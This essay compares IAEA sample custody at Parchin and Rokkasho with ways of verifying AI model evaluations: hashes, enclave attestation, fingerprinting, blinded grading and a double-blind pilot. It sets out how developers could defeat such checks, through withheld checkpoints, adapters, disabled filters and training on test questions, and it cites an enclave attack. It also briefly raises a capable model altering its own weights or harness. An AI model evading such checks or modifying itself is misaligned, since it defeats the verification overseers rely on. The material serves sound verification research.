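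Nuclear material travels in special vials inside sealed protective containers. An operator who has removed uranium from a drum could try to hide this by having good powder from somewhere else sent to the laboratory. A seal applied in the inspector's presence protects the vial only after it is sealed, so inspectors also have to see the powder come out of the drum they chose.

Inspectors carry swipes to Seibersdorf by hand or send them by secure shipment. In a hot cell, a heavily shielded room for handling radioactive material, a mechanical arm takes the swipes, which then travel in a shielded container. Samples above the normal radiation limit for shipment go straight to the Nuclear Material Laboratory, because the clean room is not licensed to handle them.

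Every handover needs a record so that people can later trace where a problem arose. In *How the AP Got the Iran Inspections Story Wrong*, Rofer (2015) writes that the standard procedure requires all parties to sign the record of each handover. Rofer took environmental samples when she worked at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. When swipes arrive, staff log them, replace their labels with codes and screen them for radioactivity before passing them on.

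The chain of custody protects a sample only after the cloth touches the wall, so it cannot show what happened to the wall before that.

### Parchin

The best-known dispute over custody concerns Parchin, a large military complex southeast of Tehran. According to the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015), member states had given the agency information that Iran installed a large cylinder there in 2000 and put up a building around it. The cylinder matched the design of a chamber for containing the detonation of up to 70 kg of high explosive. Weapon designers can use such a chamber for hydrodynamic experiments, in which explosives compress a metal stand-in for a bomb's core and instruments record whether it compresses evenly. According to the same information, the building was in use until late 2003.

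The agency first asked for access in February 2012 and did not get inside until September 2015. Meanwhile, satellite images showed Iran covering the building, replacing parts of its walls and roof, and demolishing five other structures nearby. Large amounts of liquid ran out of the building, and workers scraped the ground over a wide area.

In July 2015, Iran and six world powers concluded a nuclear deal, and Iran separately agreed with the IAEA to settle the remaining questions about its past work. The arrangement for Parchin was confidential, but the following month the Associated Press (AP) reported on a draft that its journalist had been allowed to copy by hand. Under the draft, transcribed in the AP's *Text of draft agreement between IAEA, Iran on inspections at Parchin*, Iran would provide photographs, videos and environmental samples, with seven samples from inside one building and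 others from two points outside the complex. Iran would use its own "authenticated" equipment but the IAEA's containers and seals. Two officials told the AP that the final text was the same. Rofer doubted this because the draft contained no sampling plan, which she would have expected in any serious agreement of the kind.

Critics said that the agency was letting Iran inspect itself. Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director general, rejected this. *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano* called the arrangements technically sound and consistent with the agency's long-established practices, but said that he had a legal duty to keep them confidential. Outsiders therefore had only his assurances and a leaked draft by which to judge the arrangements.

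Iranian staff took swipe samples from the building in the days before 20 September 2015, when Amano and his deputy for safeguards, Tero Varjoranta, walked through it. They found it empty and recently renovated. The next day, in *IAEA Director General's Remarks to the Press on Visit to Iran*, Amano confirmed that the Iranian side had taken the samples and said that the agency had monitored the process, took responsibility for it and could vouch that the samples were authentic. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2015) reproduces his report to the agency's board, which describes "full Agency monitoring".

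Iranian officials described the sampling differently. The Times of Israel's *Iran* quotes one of them, Najafi, as saying that Iran had let no inspector into Parchin to take samples or supervise the sampling. This may be compatible with Amano's account. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *IAEA Visit to the Parchin Site*, Iranian staff took the samples under the direction of inspectors who were not physically there, so Amano could call this monitoring while Najafi could tell an audience at home that no inspector had entered the site.

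Whether the arrangement was sound depends mainly on how well someone can supervise from a distance. Rauf defended the use of Iranian technicians, partly because it would remove the risk of an inspector's clothes contaminating the site. But he assumed that inspectors would be present and able to watch the swiping directly, so his defence does not fully apply to what happened.

Rofer argued that it does not matter who takes the samples if the agency devises the plan and controls the chain of custody. Before the sampling at Parchin, she sketched how this might work if inspectors could not enter the building. Both sides go to a shop together and buy sealed memory cards, so that neither can load old footage onto them. They put the cards into cameras and seal the cameras. They also buy a small, unusual object, such as a toy, which has to appear in every picture to show that the picture was not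 taken earlier. The inspectors wait at the nearest permitted point and use live video and satellite positioning to check that the technicians are in the right place. The IAEA's general rules call for "redundant continuous surveillance" of sampling, but the agency did not publish enough about Parchin for outsiders to judge how closely it followed a scheme like hers.

The two sides also disagreed about precedent. Varjoranta said that a country's own nationals had taken samples in 40 other cases, according to Radio Zamaneh's *Nuclear agency approves sample protocols at Iranian site*. Olli Heinonen, who had earlier held Varjoranta's post, knew of no other case in which a country under investigation for possible weapons work had been allowed to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *UN agency* (2015). They could both be right, since the 40 cases may have been routine visits to declared facilities,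 where letting plant staff take swipes is a smaller concession than letting a country under investigation take its own samples.

The results counted somewhat against Iran's account. Iran had said that the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but the IAEA found no explosive compounds or precursors that would have indicated long-term storage. In a footnote, it reported two particles of natural uranium that appeared to have been chemically processed, which it considered too few to show a connection with the use of nuclear material. New satellite images also supported earlier indications of a large cylinder at the site in 2000. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's statements about the building and that the work since 2012 had "seriously undermined" its ability to verify them.

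Others gave more weight to the two particles. American officials considered them consistent with evidence linking Parchin to past weapons work, according to *Uranium Provides New Clue on Iran's Past Nuclear Arms Work* (Solomon, 2016). *Revisiting Parchin* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2017) argued that the particles suggested undeclared uranium at the site. It also argued that the sampling arrangement had failed to resolve the matter and had made it harder for the agency to go back.

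The results cannot show whether Iran tampered with the samples. Clean cloths from elsewhere would have produced almost the same findings as honest swipes of a building that Iran had spent years renovating. A careful forger would probably have added some traces of explosives to support Iran's story, so their absence is weak evidence against an elaborate fraud. The renovation damaged the evidence more than the doubt about who took the samples, because inspectors would have swiped the same new surfaces even if they had taken all the samples themselves. Rofer had warned before the sampling that if nothing turned up, nobody could tell whether the experiments had never happened or Iran had cleaned up well.

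### Fingerprinting the weights

For an AI model, the equivalent task is to show that the evaluators tested the same model that the developer trained, or that users now have. The parallels with the agency's procedure are inferences from how the technical tools work.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file gives the same hash on any computer, but changing a single weight in the eighth decimal place gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights, so a developer can publish a model's hash without revealing the model. An evaluator who later receives a file can calculate its hash, and if it matches the published one, the file is the one the developer hashed.

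To cheat, a developer would need two models with the same hash, a harmless one for the evaluators and a dangerous one for use. The best known general method is to keep producing variants of both until a harmless one matches a dangerous one, which takes about 2^128 (3 × 10^38) attempts. A machine that made a billion trillion attempts every second would need around 10 billion years.

Hashing a large model is also quick. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes two terabytes, and a processor that hashes two gigabytes a second would finish in about 17 minutes. Developers can speed this up by splitting the file into pieces, hashing each one, and hashing the list of hashes. An inspector can then check one piece against the published value without reading the rest.

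A hash identifies a model file better than the IAEA can identify any physical sample. It shows directly that the file's contents are unchanged, even if an adversary handled it in transit, whereas a seal shows only that nobody opened the bag.

But hashes are almost too strict. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits to make it cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model's answers hardly change. The evaluators then need to witness the rounding, or repeat it themselves, to confirm that the rounded model came from the original. They could also test the rounded version, which is the one people use.

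The larger difficulty is ensuring that the hash is calculated honestly. If the model stays on the developer's machines, as a rival state would insist, the developer could run one model and report the hash of another. The evaluators would then face the same problem the IAEA would have faced if Iran had filmed the right building but taken swipe samples from a different one.

### Secure enclaves and attestation

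A secure enclave addresses this by having the processor, instead of its owner, report what is running. It is a mode in which the processor encrypts the memory it is using, so that even the people who run the machine cannot read it. Several makers of ordinary processors offer such modes, and so does Nvidia for recent versions of the chips that run most AI models. The report that the processor produces is called an attestation. A test could work like this:

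1. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip and publishes a certificate for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. The developer and the evaluators agree on a program to run the test, and each side inspects its code.
3. The developer's machine loads the program into an enclave, and the processor hashes it.
4. The evaluators send a random number. The processor signs a statement containing that number and the program's hash.
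5. The evaluators check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and the hash against the program they agreed on. They then send their questions to the enclave in encrypted form.
6. The program loads the model, hashes its weights, runs the test and reports the scores together with the hash.

The random number has the same purpose as the toy in Rofer's photographs. Without it, the developer could record a genuine attestation and replay it later while running something else. The weights stay on the developer's premises and the developer does not see the questions, as long as the enclave is secure and the program leaks neither.

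That last condition is hard to meet when the suspect owns the building. Enclaves were developed largely to protect cloud computing customers from the cloud company's staff and from each other. Their manufacturers generally do not promise protection against someone who can take the machine apart. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that relies on this kind of physical access. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted data. The encryption always turned the same data at the same address into the same code, and the researchers used these patterns to recover signing keys from recent Intel enclaves. With such a key, an attacker can forge attestations for programs that are not running in an enclave. The researchers showed that they could also use this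 to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

Manufacturers may fix this weakness, but a state can spend far more than $1,000 finding the next one and can work on the machine in private for months. The signing keys raise another problem, because the companies that issue the certificates are mostly American. China would have to trust that no American agency could obtain a false certificate, and the United States would have the same worry about Chinese chips.

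Inspectors could borrow from the nuclear procedure by choosing the machine at random from a large stock just before the test, much as Rofer's two teams buy their memory cards from a shop, then sealing its case and keeping cameras on it throughout. An attacker would then have to get past the seal and the cameras as well as the encryption. Mauricio Baker and colleagues take a similar view of redundancy in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on AI. Only one relies on security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They acknowledge that some of this technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested.

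### Detecting a substitute from its answers

Often an outsider can only send questions to a model over the internet. The company may be answering with a different model from the one tested, perhaps because it is cheaper to run. The outsider can check for this by asking the same questions many times and comparing the answers with those of a reference copy of the tested model. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single different answer doesn't prove that the model has changed, but if the models are the same, each answer should appear about as often from both.

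Suppose the reference copy answers "yes" to a question 60 per cent of the time and a substitute says "yes" 50 per cent of the time. To detect the switch 95 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the outsider needs about 265 answers. If the company sends one request in ten to the substitute, the overall rate falls from 60 to 59 per cent, and the outsider needs about 26,000 answers. Using many questions at once makes the test more efficient, but a tenfold smaller difference still takes about a hundred times as many answers to detect.

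*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied a test of this general kind to companies offering Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. Of the 31 services tested, 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of the published weights. The differences do not necessarily indicate fraud, since rounding the weights or a software error could also cause them. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai and colleagues, 2025) examined companies that substitute another model and try to avoid detection. Tests based only on the text of the answers worked poorly when the substitute was a rounded version of the same model or when the company used it for only some requests, chosen at random. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word made detection easier, but many companies do not provide them.

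Llama is a convenient case because anyone can download a reference copy. The reference copy of a secret model would have to run in an enclave or under some other supervision, and the statistical test would be only as reliable as that arrangement. The test questions also have to look like ordinary requests, because the company could otherwise recognise them and send them to the right model.

### What a matching hash leaves open

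A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not that they contain the developer's best model. A developer saves many versions during training and could submit an early one, with a genuine hash, while withholding a more capable one. In safeguards terms, the sample would be authentic but the developer's declaration would be incomplete.

Closing this gap requires evidence about the training. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally record a hash of the weights they are working on. The developer would later have to show inspectors a training history that accounts for the recorded hashes, and inspectors could rerun parts of it to check whether they produce the weights the developer claims. If the developer had secretly trained a version further, the chips would have recorded hashes that the declared history could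 not explain. But this works only for chips that inspectors know about. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, would therefore have states move large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities and open them to monitoring.

The developer can also change the model after the test. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training, can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. This changes the weights and therefore the hash, so anyone who rechecks the hash will notice. But a developer can instead store the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, which the software combines with the original weights when it runs. The main file then keeps its old hash while the model behaves differently, so the check has to cover everything the machine loads.

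The chain of custody should include the harness, since a company can add a program for controlling laboratory equipment, or switch off a filter that blocked dangerous answers, without changing the weights. An inspector can hash the instructions, the filters and the list of tools, and require a new test when one of them changes. But software companies change these things constantly, so an inspectorate would have to decide which changes are big enough to require a new test. The hashes also cannot cover the internet, so a model that can search the web may be able to do things in December that it could not do in June, even if every file is unchanged.

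Rechecking every machine would be expensive, but inspectors could check a random sample, using the same formula as for plutonium cans to set its size. If a company runs a model on 10,000 servers and has altered 100 of them, checking 296 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only one, inspectors would need to check 9,500 for the same chance of finding it. Unlike the plutonium thief with his ten cans, a government that wants an unrestricted model for its own weapons scientists may need only a few servers.

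## Coded samples and keeping secrets on both sides

With an unbroken chain of custody, the agency knows which wall a swipe came from. It is better if the analysts who measure the swipe don't know, so agency staff replace its label with a code when it arrives. According to Dixit, this removes information about both the country and the place of collection.

### What the code hides

The agency has to keep a key that matches codes to places, because evaluators in Vienna later compare each result with what the state declared about a particular building. Outside laboratories can't have the key, since they could use it to undo the coding. The code therefore protects a state from the laboratories but not from the agency.

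Some agency staff may also handle a swipe before it has a code. Dixit says swipes are relabelled before the first screening for radioactivity, while Wagman says this happens afterwards. If Wagman is right, whoever does the screening could know which country a swipe came from and also get the first indication of what is on it.

The laboratories do need some information about the samples. They get a list of the analyses wanted for nuclear material. A laboratory that receives a swipe presumably also has to know how radioactive it is, because a heavily contaminated cloth could spoil a clean room.

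A dishonest analyst who doesn't know whose sample he has can't easily ignore a particle to help an ally, or report one that isn't there. A government that wants its own laboratory to clear a friendly state also can't tell the laboratory which result to change.

An analyst can also treat countries differently without meaning to. Suppose one particle in 2,000 on a cloth is highly enriched. If the analyst knows the cloth comes from a suspect state and so checks 5,000 particles, he has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that is highly enriched. If he believes it comes from a harmless research reactor and checks 1,000, his chance is 39 per cent. This difference would arise even if all his measurements were accurate.

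The code also limits what a laboratory can leak. Some governments with laboratories in the network would like to know what happens in a rival's enrichment plant, but a list of isotope ratios is much less useful to an intelligence service or a newspaper without the name of the plant.

### Guessing the origin from the dust

The contents of a swipe can reveal where it was taken, even when the label no longer shows it. An analyst who can work out a plant's history from its dust, as the agency did in Iraq, may well be able to guess which plant it is.

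Suppose one in twenty of a laboratory's swipes comes from a certain country, and a particular mixture of isotopes appears on 40 per cent of that country's swipes and 1 per cent of everyone else's. An analyst who finds the mixture can be 68 per cent sure of the country. A recently made particle of uranium enriched to 60 per cent would point strongly to Iran, which began enriching to that level in 2021, because no other state without nuclear weapons is known to have done so since. The date a batch arrives can also be a clue to its origin, if newspapers reported an inspection a few weeks earlier.

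The agency's blind control samples make such guesses less certain, because the agency may have planted the suspicious particle itself. An analyst also can't guess from the composition until he has measured it, so the code still protects earlier decisions, such as how many particles to check. The code is weakest when he has a strange result and must decide whether to repeat the measurement or dismiss it as contamination, and a second laboratory's result is better protection then.

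### The laboratory inside the plant at Rokkasho

At Rokkasho in northern Japan, a code could not hide where a sample came from, because the inspectors' laboratory there serves a single site. The plant is designed to separate plutonium and uranium from 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, far more than any plant the agency had safeguarded before. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) describes how more than 50 experts from five countries, the European Commission and the agency met between 1988 and 1992 to work out how to inspect a plant of this size. Among other things, they recommended putting an inspectors' laboratory on the site.

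Speed was one reason to analyze samples on site. Inspectors planned to verify the material inside the plant about every ten days, and *Back-up plan for On-Site Laboratory at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* calls it impractical to ship so many samples elsewhere. The on-site laboratory can also work with larger portions than the dried samples sent to Seibersdorf, and it can return its waste to the plant. The operator also has less paperwork and less risk of an accident with the plutonium.

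The agency and Japan have run the laboratory together since 2005, according to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority. It occupies part of a building in the plant. *The safeguards analysis applied to the RRP* explains that the agency's staff measure dissolved fuel and plutonium solution there jointly with staff from the Nuclear Material Control Center, which works for the Japanese state, not for the plant's operator. Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards authority, has a similar laboratory at La Hague in France. CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service, reports that the Commission's scientists helped set up the Rokkasho laboratory.

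Dissolved fuel is too radioactive for inspectors to sample by hand, so they have to use the operator's automatic sampling system, which could in principle fill their vials from the wrong tank. The agency therefore installed a second system that follows each vial from the laboratory to the sampling bench and back. It checks that nobody has tampered with the vial, empty or full, and that the liquid came from the right tank.

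Shared equipment created other problems. An operator who sees the inspectors' result before declaring his own can declare the same number. Under the agency's policy, neither the operator nor the state should normally receive the agency's measurements until the operator has made his declaration. The agency also had to make sure that the state could not use its knowledge of the shared instruments to help the operator cheat. Most of these instruments had few or no such protections when they were installed, and adding them later was expensive. Johnson and Ehinger conclude that the agency may do better to own its instruments outright where it can.

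If the joint laboratory were unavailable, the work would move to the operator's own analytical laboratory under the back-up plan. The inspectors would then be checking the operator's figures on the operator's premises, which are far from neutral ground.

Rokkasho is probably the closest nuclear precedent for testing an AI model on its owner's premises. Johnson and Ehinger do not discuss AI, so the comparison is an inference. An inspectorate could keep its own machines in a locked room at the developer's data centre and track every file that enters, as the agency tracks its vials. It could also require the developer to state how well the model performs before showing the developer any results. Johnson and Ehinger also describe a precedent for handling model weights. When a plant's design is too sensitive for the agency to take away, they recommend keeping the documents in a controlled area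 on site, under the seals of both the agency and the state, so that neither can open them without the other finding out.

But Japan wanted this arrangement to work, and it largely paid for the meetings of the forum that recommended it. A state that saw the inspectors as spies would presumably be much less willing to give them a room.

### Recognising a model from its answers

An evaluator could code an AI model by calling it "Model 7" and deleting any mention of the developer from the model's answers. Readers could still identify the developer if the remaining text is distinctive enough.

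A chat model's answers are very distinctive. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts by their source, on 10,000 answers from each model and tested it on the rest. The classifier named the right model for 97.1 per cent of the test answers, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

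Removing the obvious clues made little difference. In a second experiment, with four smaller models whose weights are public, the classifier was right 96.3 per cent of the time. When the researchers told these models to write plain text without bold type or lists, accuracy fell only to 91.4 per cent. The classifier also stayed more than 90 per cent accurate after another model rephrased or translated the answers. Much of the signal comes from which words a model tends to use. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) reports that accuracy among the five chat models was still 88.9 per cent after the words of each answer were shuffled, and that a much simpler program that only counted words and pairs of words reached 85.5 per cent.

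Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of the same Chinese model, Qwen2.5, the classifier of Sun and colleagues was right 59.8 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. For the two most similar sizes it was right only 63.1 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. But these figures are for single answers, and an evaluator would have many. If the classifier's errors were independent and equally common for both models, a majority verdict over 101 answers would be right more than 99 per cent of the time.

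The models in that study date from 2024, but later researchers have needed much less text because they choose the questions. The LLMmap method distinguished 42 model versions with over 95 per cent accuracy after eight specially written exchanges, according to *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a method that identifies a model by how often it gives each single-token answer (a word or part of one) to harmless questions. *One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) describes a similar method that uses sequences of whole numbers.

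Some methods fail on models that weren't used to develop them. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise model families by how many tokens a service counted in a given prompt. The method worked perfectly on the models used to develop it. On models kept back for the final test, only half the comparisons were usable, and the method recognised only half of the related pairs among them.

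*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds that identifying a model from its ordinary text depends on the model's instructions and the settings that control how it chooses words. An evaluator could vary both to disguise a model. But instructions strong enough to hide a model's style might also change how well it does the task, in which case the test would no longer measure the model's usual performance.

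*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) objects that most studies have the classifier choose from a short fixed list, which shows little about how well it can tell closely related models apart. A short list is realistic for frontier models, though, because only a handful of companies make them and each has few current models at a time. Anyone can buy access to the released models and collect thousands of answers for comparison. No such samples are available for an unreleased model, but it may still write like its predecessors. If it solves problems that no released model can, the evaluator has another clue.

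A code will not hide a frontier model's developer from an evaluator who wants to know, because the evaluator can question the model for hours and compare it with its competitors. A nuclear analyst, by contrast, has only the dust on a cloth and may never have seen dust from the same plant before.

### Blinding the graders

A code can still be useful for hiding a model's identity from the people who grade its answers, since many of them do not need to talk to the model. A computer can check whether a program runs, but when a biologist judges whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen, her opinion of the company or its home country could affect the grade.

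An evaluator could remove names from the transcripts, put them into the same plain format and mix answers from several models. The biologist would grade them in random order, and the evaluator would open the key only after she had submitted her grades. She might still recognise a familiar style, but she would have only a few transcripts and no trained classifier. Removing the formatting would do more to hide a model's identity from her than from a computer, since headings, lists and bold type are the easiest clues to notice. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* reports that these formatting features alone identified the right chat model 73.1 per cent of the time.

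Companies that compare chatbots already use blind judges. VentureBeat reports that Prolific, which recruits people for research, has members of the public rate models without seeing their brands. This keeps the brand from swaying their ratings, though the task is much less sensitive than judging advice about pathogens.

Even when judges don't know a model's name, its owner can still choose what to submit. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a leading AI company that tested 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between the answers of two unnamed models, and then published the best version's score. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, the best score would be about 7 points too high on average. An inspectorate would therefore need a rule that the developer names its model before the test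 and that every result counts.

### Two sets of secrets

A nuclear safeguards laboratory has little to hide from the state under inspection. The IAEA publishes its sampling formulas and describes its instruments in a manual, and knowing how titration works doesn't help an operator replace missing uranium. By contrast, an AI developer who has seen the test questions can train the model on the answers.

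A model that would otherwise score 60 per cent on a test will score 68 per cent if its developer has seen a fifth of the questions and trained it to answer those perfectly. Developers can also train a model on test questions by accident, because they use vast amounts of text that may include a published test. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of the 31 models it examined.

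*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the resulting conflict a mutual privacy problem. The developer's own secret is the model's weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars to train even by that paper's older figures. If the evaluator sends the questions over the internet, the developer's computers receive them in readable form. The developer can promise in a contract not to store them, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. If the developer hands over the weights instead, it has to trust the evaluator.

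Within one country, a government can receive both the models and the test data, but rival states have no common government to do this. In July 2026, the American standards institute NIST announced a voluntary programme that works this way, according to Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*. Developers submit their models, other organisations submit unpublished data, and NIST tests the models on that data using isolated machines. The programme started with image analysis in fields such as genomics.

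A secure enclave, the encrypted processor mode that can also report what it is running, offers a way to run a test on a model without the owner of either one revealing it to the other side. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes an early attempt in 2024 by the British AI Safety Institute, the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's own model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds on a joint call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, and people spent the rest preparing the test and agreeing to it. The institute could see the model's architecture, which a company would normally want to hide.

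*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a similar prototype that other researchers built on Amazon's enclaves. The enclave's signed report covers the basic software it starts from, so users can reject a version once someone finds a flaw in it.

### The Double Blind Evals pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google announced the first test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are private. One set of questions came from MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces AI benchmarks, and the other from Singapore's AI safety institute. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran the MLCommons test. Miles Brundage, who favours an "IAEA for AI", works at AVERI and co-wrote *Double Blind Evals*.

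The enclave had to protect the two sides from each other. If both sides could read the whole program, they could check that it would not reveal their secrets. But the code that runs a model may itself be a trade secret, and so may an evaluator's scoring method. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side doesn't need to know how the hidden code combines them.

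The full procedure works like this:

1. The developer prepares the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the questions and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents the enclave. This party can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
3. Each side separately asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software and compares it with the expected value.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, the two sides exchange fake versions of the model and the questions, so that each can write and try out its code without seeing the real thing.
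5. Both send their code and their secret files into the enclave in encrypted form.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever the two sides have agreed on, and shuts down.

In the pilot, the model ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip in Google's cloud. The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the questions beforehand, decrypted the answers and had its own staff grade them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

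"Double-blind" means something different here than in medicine, where neither the patient nor the doctor knows who received the drug. AVERI's graders knew they were grading a Google model. The pilot hid the weights and the questions, whereas the agency codes samples to hide where they came from. The pilot therefore addresses a problem that nuclear laboratories largely do not have.

Google can't see the answers, so if an evaluator reports that its model gave dangerous advice, Google can't check whether the grader misread the answer. This problem would be much more serious between rival states. An inspectorate could keep the encrypted transcripts and let an agreed third party open them if the two sides disagreed.

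*Double Blind Evals* reports no scores, so the pilot is evidence about the procedure and not about the model's safety. The model, Flash Lite, was not among the most capable at the time of the test, although Google and OpenMined call it "frontier-class". Its larger relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked only 118th of 248 models in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash (Sep 2025)*. Flash Lite was also small enough to fit on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A two-terabyte model would need at least 25 such chips for its weights alone, and the chips would have to exchange data constantly. The team behind the 2024 test had already warned that the timing of these exchanges could reveal something about the model.

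Trask and colleagues acknowledge several other gaps. Google's software for running Gemini uses private components, and replacing them all with public ones would have been too much work, so some code was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. The unchecked code handled the questions in readable form inside the enclave, and it belonged to Google, which was not supposed to learn them.

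Outsiders also could not rebuild all the software to check it. When anyone can build an identical copy of a program from its published source, one honest person who gets a different result can expose a substitution. Google publishes the source of the enclave's operating system and the expected hashes, and outsiders have validated its build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can reproduce it exactly. Google's own service also signed and verified the attestation, so the evaluators had to trust Google to report honestly on a machine in its own data centre.

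The questions are in one respect harder to protect than the weights, because they contain far less data. Five hundred questions of 100 words each take up about 300 kilobytes. Hidden code that sent out only 100 bits a second, perhaps by slightly varying the machine's response times, could leak them all in under seven hours. Two terabytes of weights would take about 5,000 years at the same rate. A slow leak is therefore a much greater risk to the evaluator than to the developer.

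Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models. They suggest that if a model altered its own weights or harness, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. But the procedure they describe hashes each layer of software as it loads, so the enclave would have to keep checking during the test to catch later changes.

### What a rival state would require

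According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud provider and a chip manufacturer would have to work together to defeat the enclave. This may have been enough to reassure AVERI, because Google had volunteered for the test and would have lost much more from a scandal than it could gain from a few hundred questions.

China could not reason in the same way about an American model in an American data centre, where the cloud company and the chip makers would be subject to American law. It also could not rely on the encryption alone, because the pilot used an Intel enclave, and the TEE.fail attack recovered signing keys from that kind of enclave.

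A rival would first want somebody other than the model's owner to control the computer running the test. Testing in a neutral country would achieve this, but the developer would have to send the weights there. The arrangement at Rokkasho avoids that problem by putting the inspectors' laboratory at the plant. For AI, the inspectorate would run its own computers on the developer's site, disconnected from outside networks, and protect them with the random selection, seals and cameras used in the chain of custody.

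Each side would also have to verify the attestation with its own software. The full procedure in *Double Blind Evals* calls for every participant to check the signatures and hashes for itself, and the pilot fell short of this only because it relied on Google's service. The gaps in the code also look fixable, but the developer would have to rewrite its private components or let the inspectorate examine them, and the operating system would need builds that others could reproduce. All this would be slow. Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review already delay such tests more than computing does, and the participants in their pilot were on good terms.

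The chips are the hardest part. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that confidential computing requires trusting the company that designs and makes the hardware. The lowest layers of a processor's software are secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues reply that these layers are the same for every customer, so the operator of one machine can't use them to single out a victim. This is a good argument if the threat is a dishonest cloud company, but a much weaker one if it is a government that could persuade the manufacturer to leave the same hidden flaw in every chip it sells.

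Two rivals could run the test once on American chips and once on Chinese ones, if both kinds had suitable enclaves and could run the model. If the scores agreed, a forger would have had to compromise both machines. But both machines would also hold the weights and the questions, and a flaw in either could reveal them.

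## Duplicate analysis in separate laboratories

The IAEA has at least two laboratories examine a swipe sample, because an analyst who leaves a suspicious particle out of his report takes a bigger risk if another laboratory has a cloth from the same bench. Analysts there may find similar particles and report them.

### Assigning a swipe to two laboratories

After staff at Seibersdorf relabel and screen a swipe, they send the screening results to the agency's information analysts. According to Wagman, these analysts choose the laboratories and give them specific instructions. She does not list the instructions, but the analysts presumably tell each laboratory whether to do bulk or particle analysis and which elements to look for.

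The agency's totals for 2024 roughly fit this description, with just under two subsamples per environmental sample, but they do not show how many subsamples went to different laboratories.

Two laboratories cannot both dissolve the same cloth, so the agency can give each a different one from the several in a sampling kit. Cloths from the same bench will not carry identical dust. Suppose they pick up an average of one highly enriched particle each, and both laboratories find every such particle they receive. By chance, 37 per cent of the cloths will have none. If each laboratory gets one cloth, then 47 per cent of the time only one will report highly enriched uranium, even though neither has made a mistake. A clean result from the second laboratory is therefore weak evidence that the first was wrong to report a particle. Two laboratories that measure well-mixed powder from a drum, however,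 should get almost the same number.

Wagman does not say what the agency does when laboratories disagree. The agency could ask both laboratories to check their work, send spare cloths to a third laboratory, or have someone measure the archived part of a dissolved swipe. She also does not say whether the agency excludes the inspected state's own laboratories, or whether each laboratory knows which other laboratory has the matching sample.

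Japan, Germany and Brazil have both network laboratories and nuclear plants under inspection, so a laboratory could in principle receive dust from its own country. This can't happen with Iran, which has no laboratory in the network. The agency could easily exclude a country's own laboratories, since it holds the key to the codes, but that would still leave the laboratories of the country's allies.

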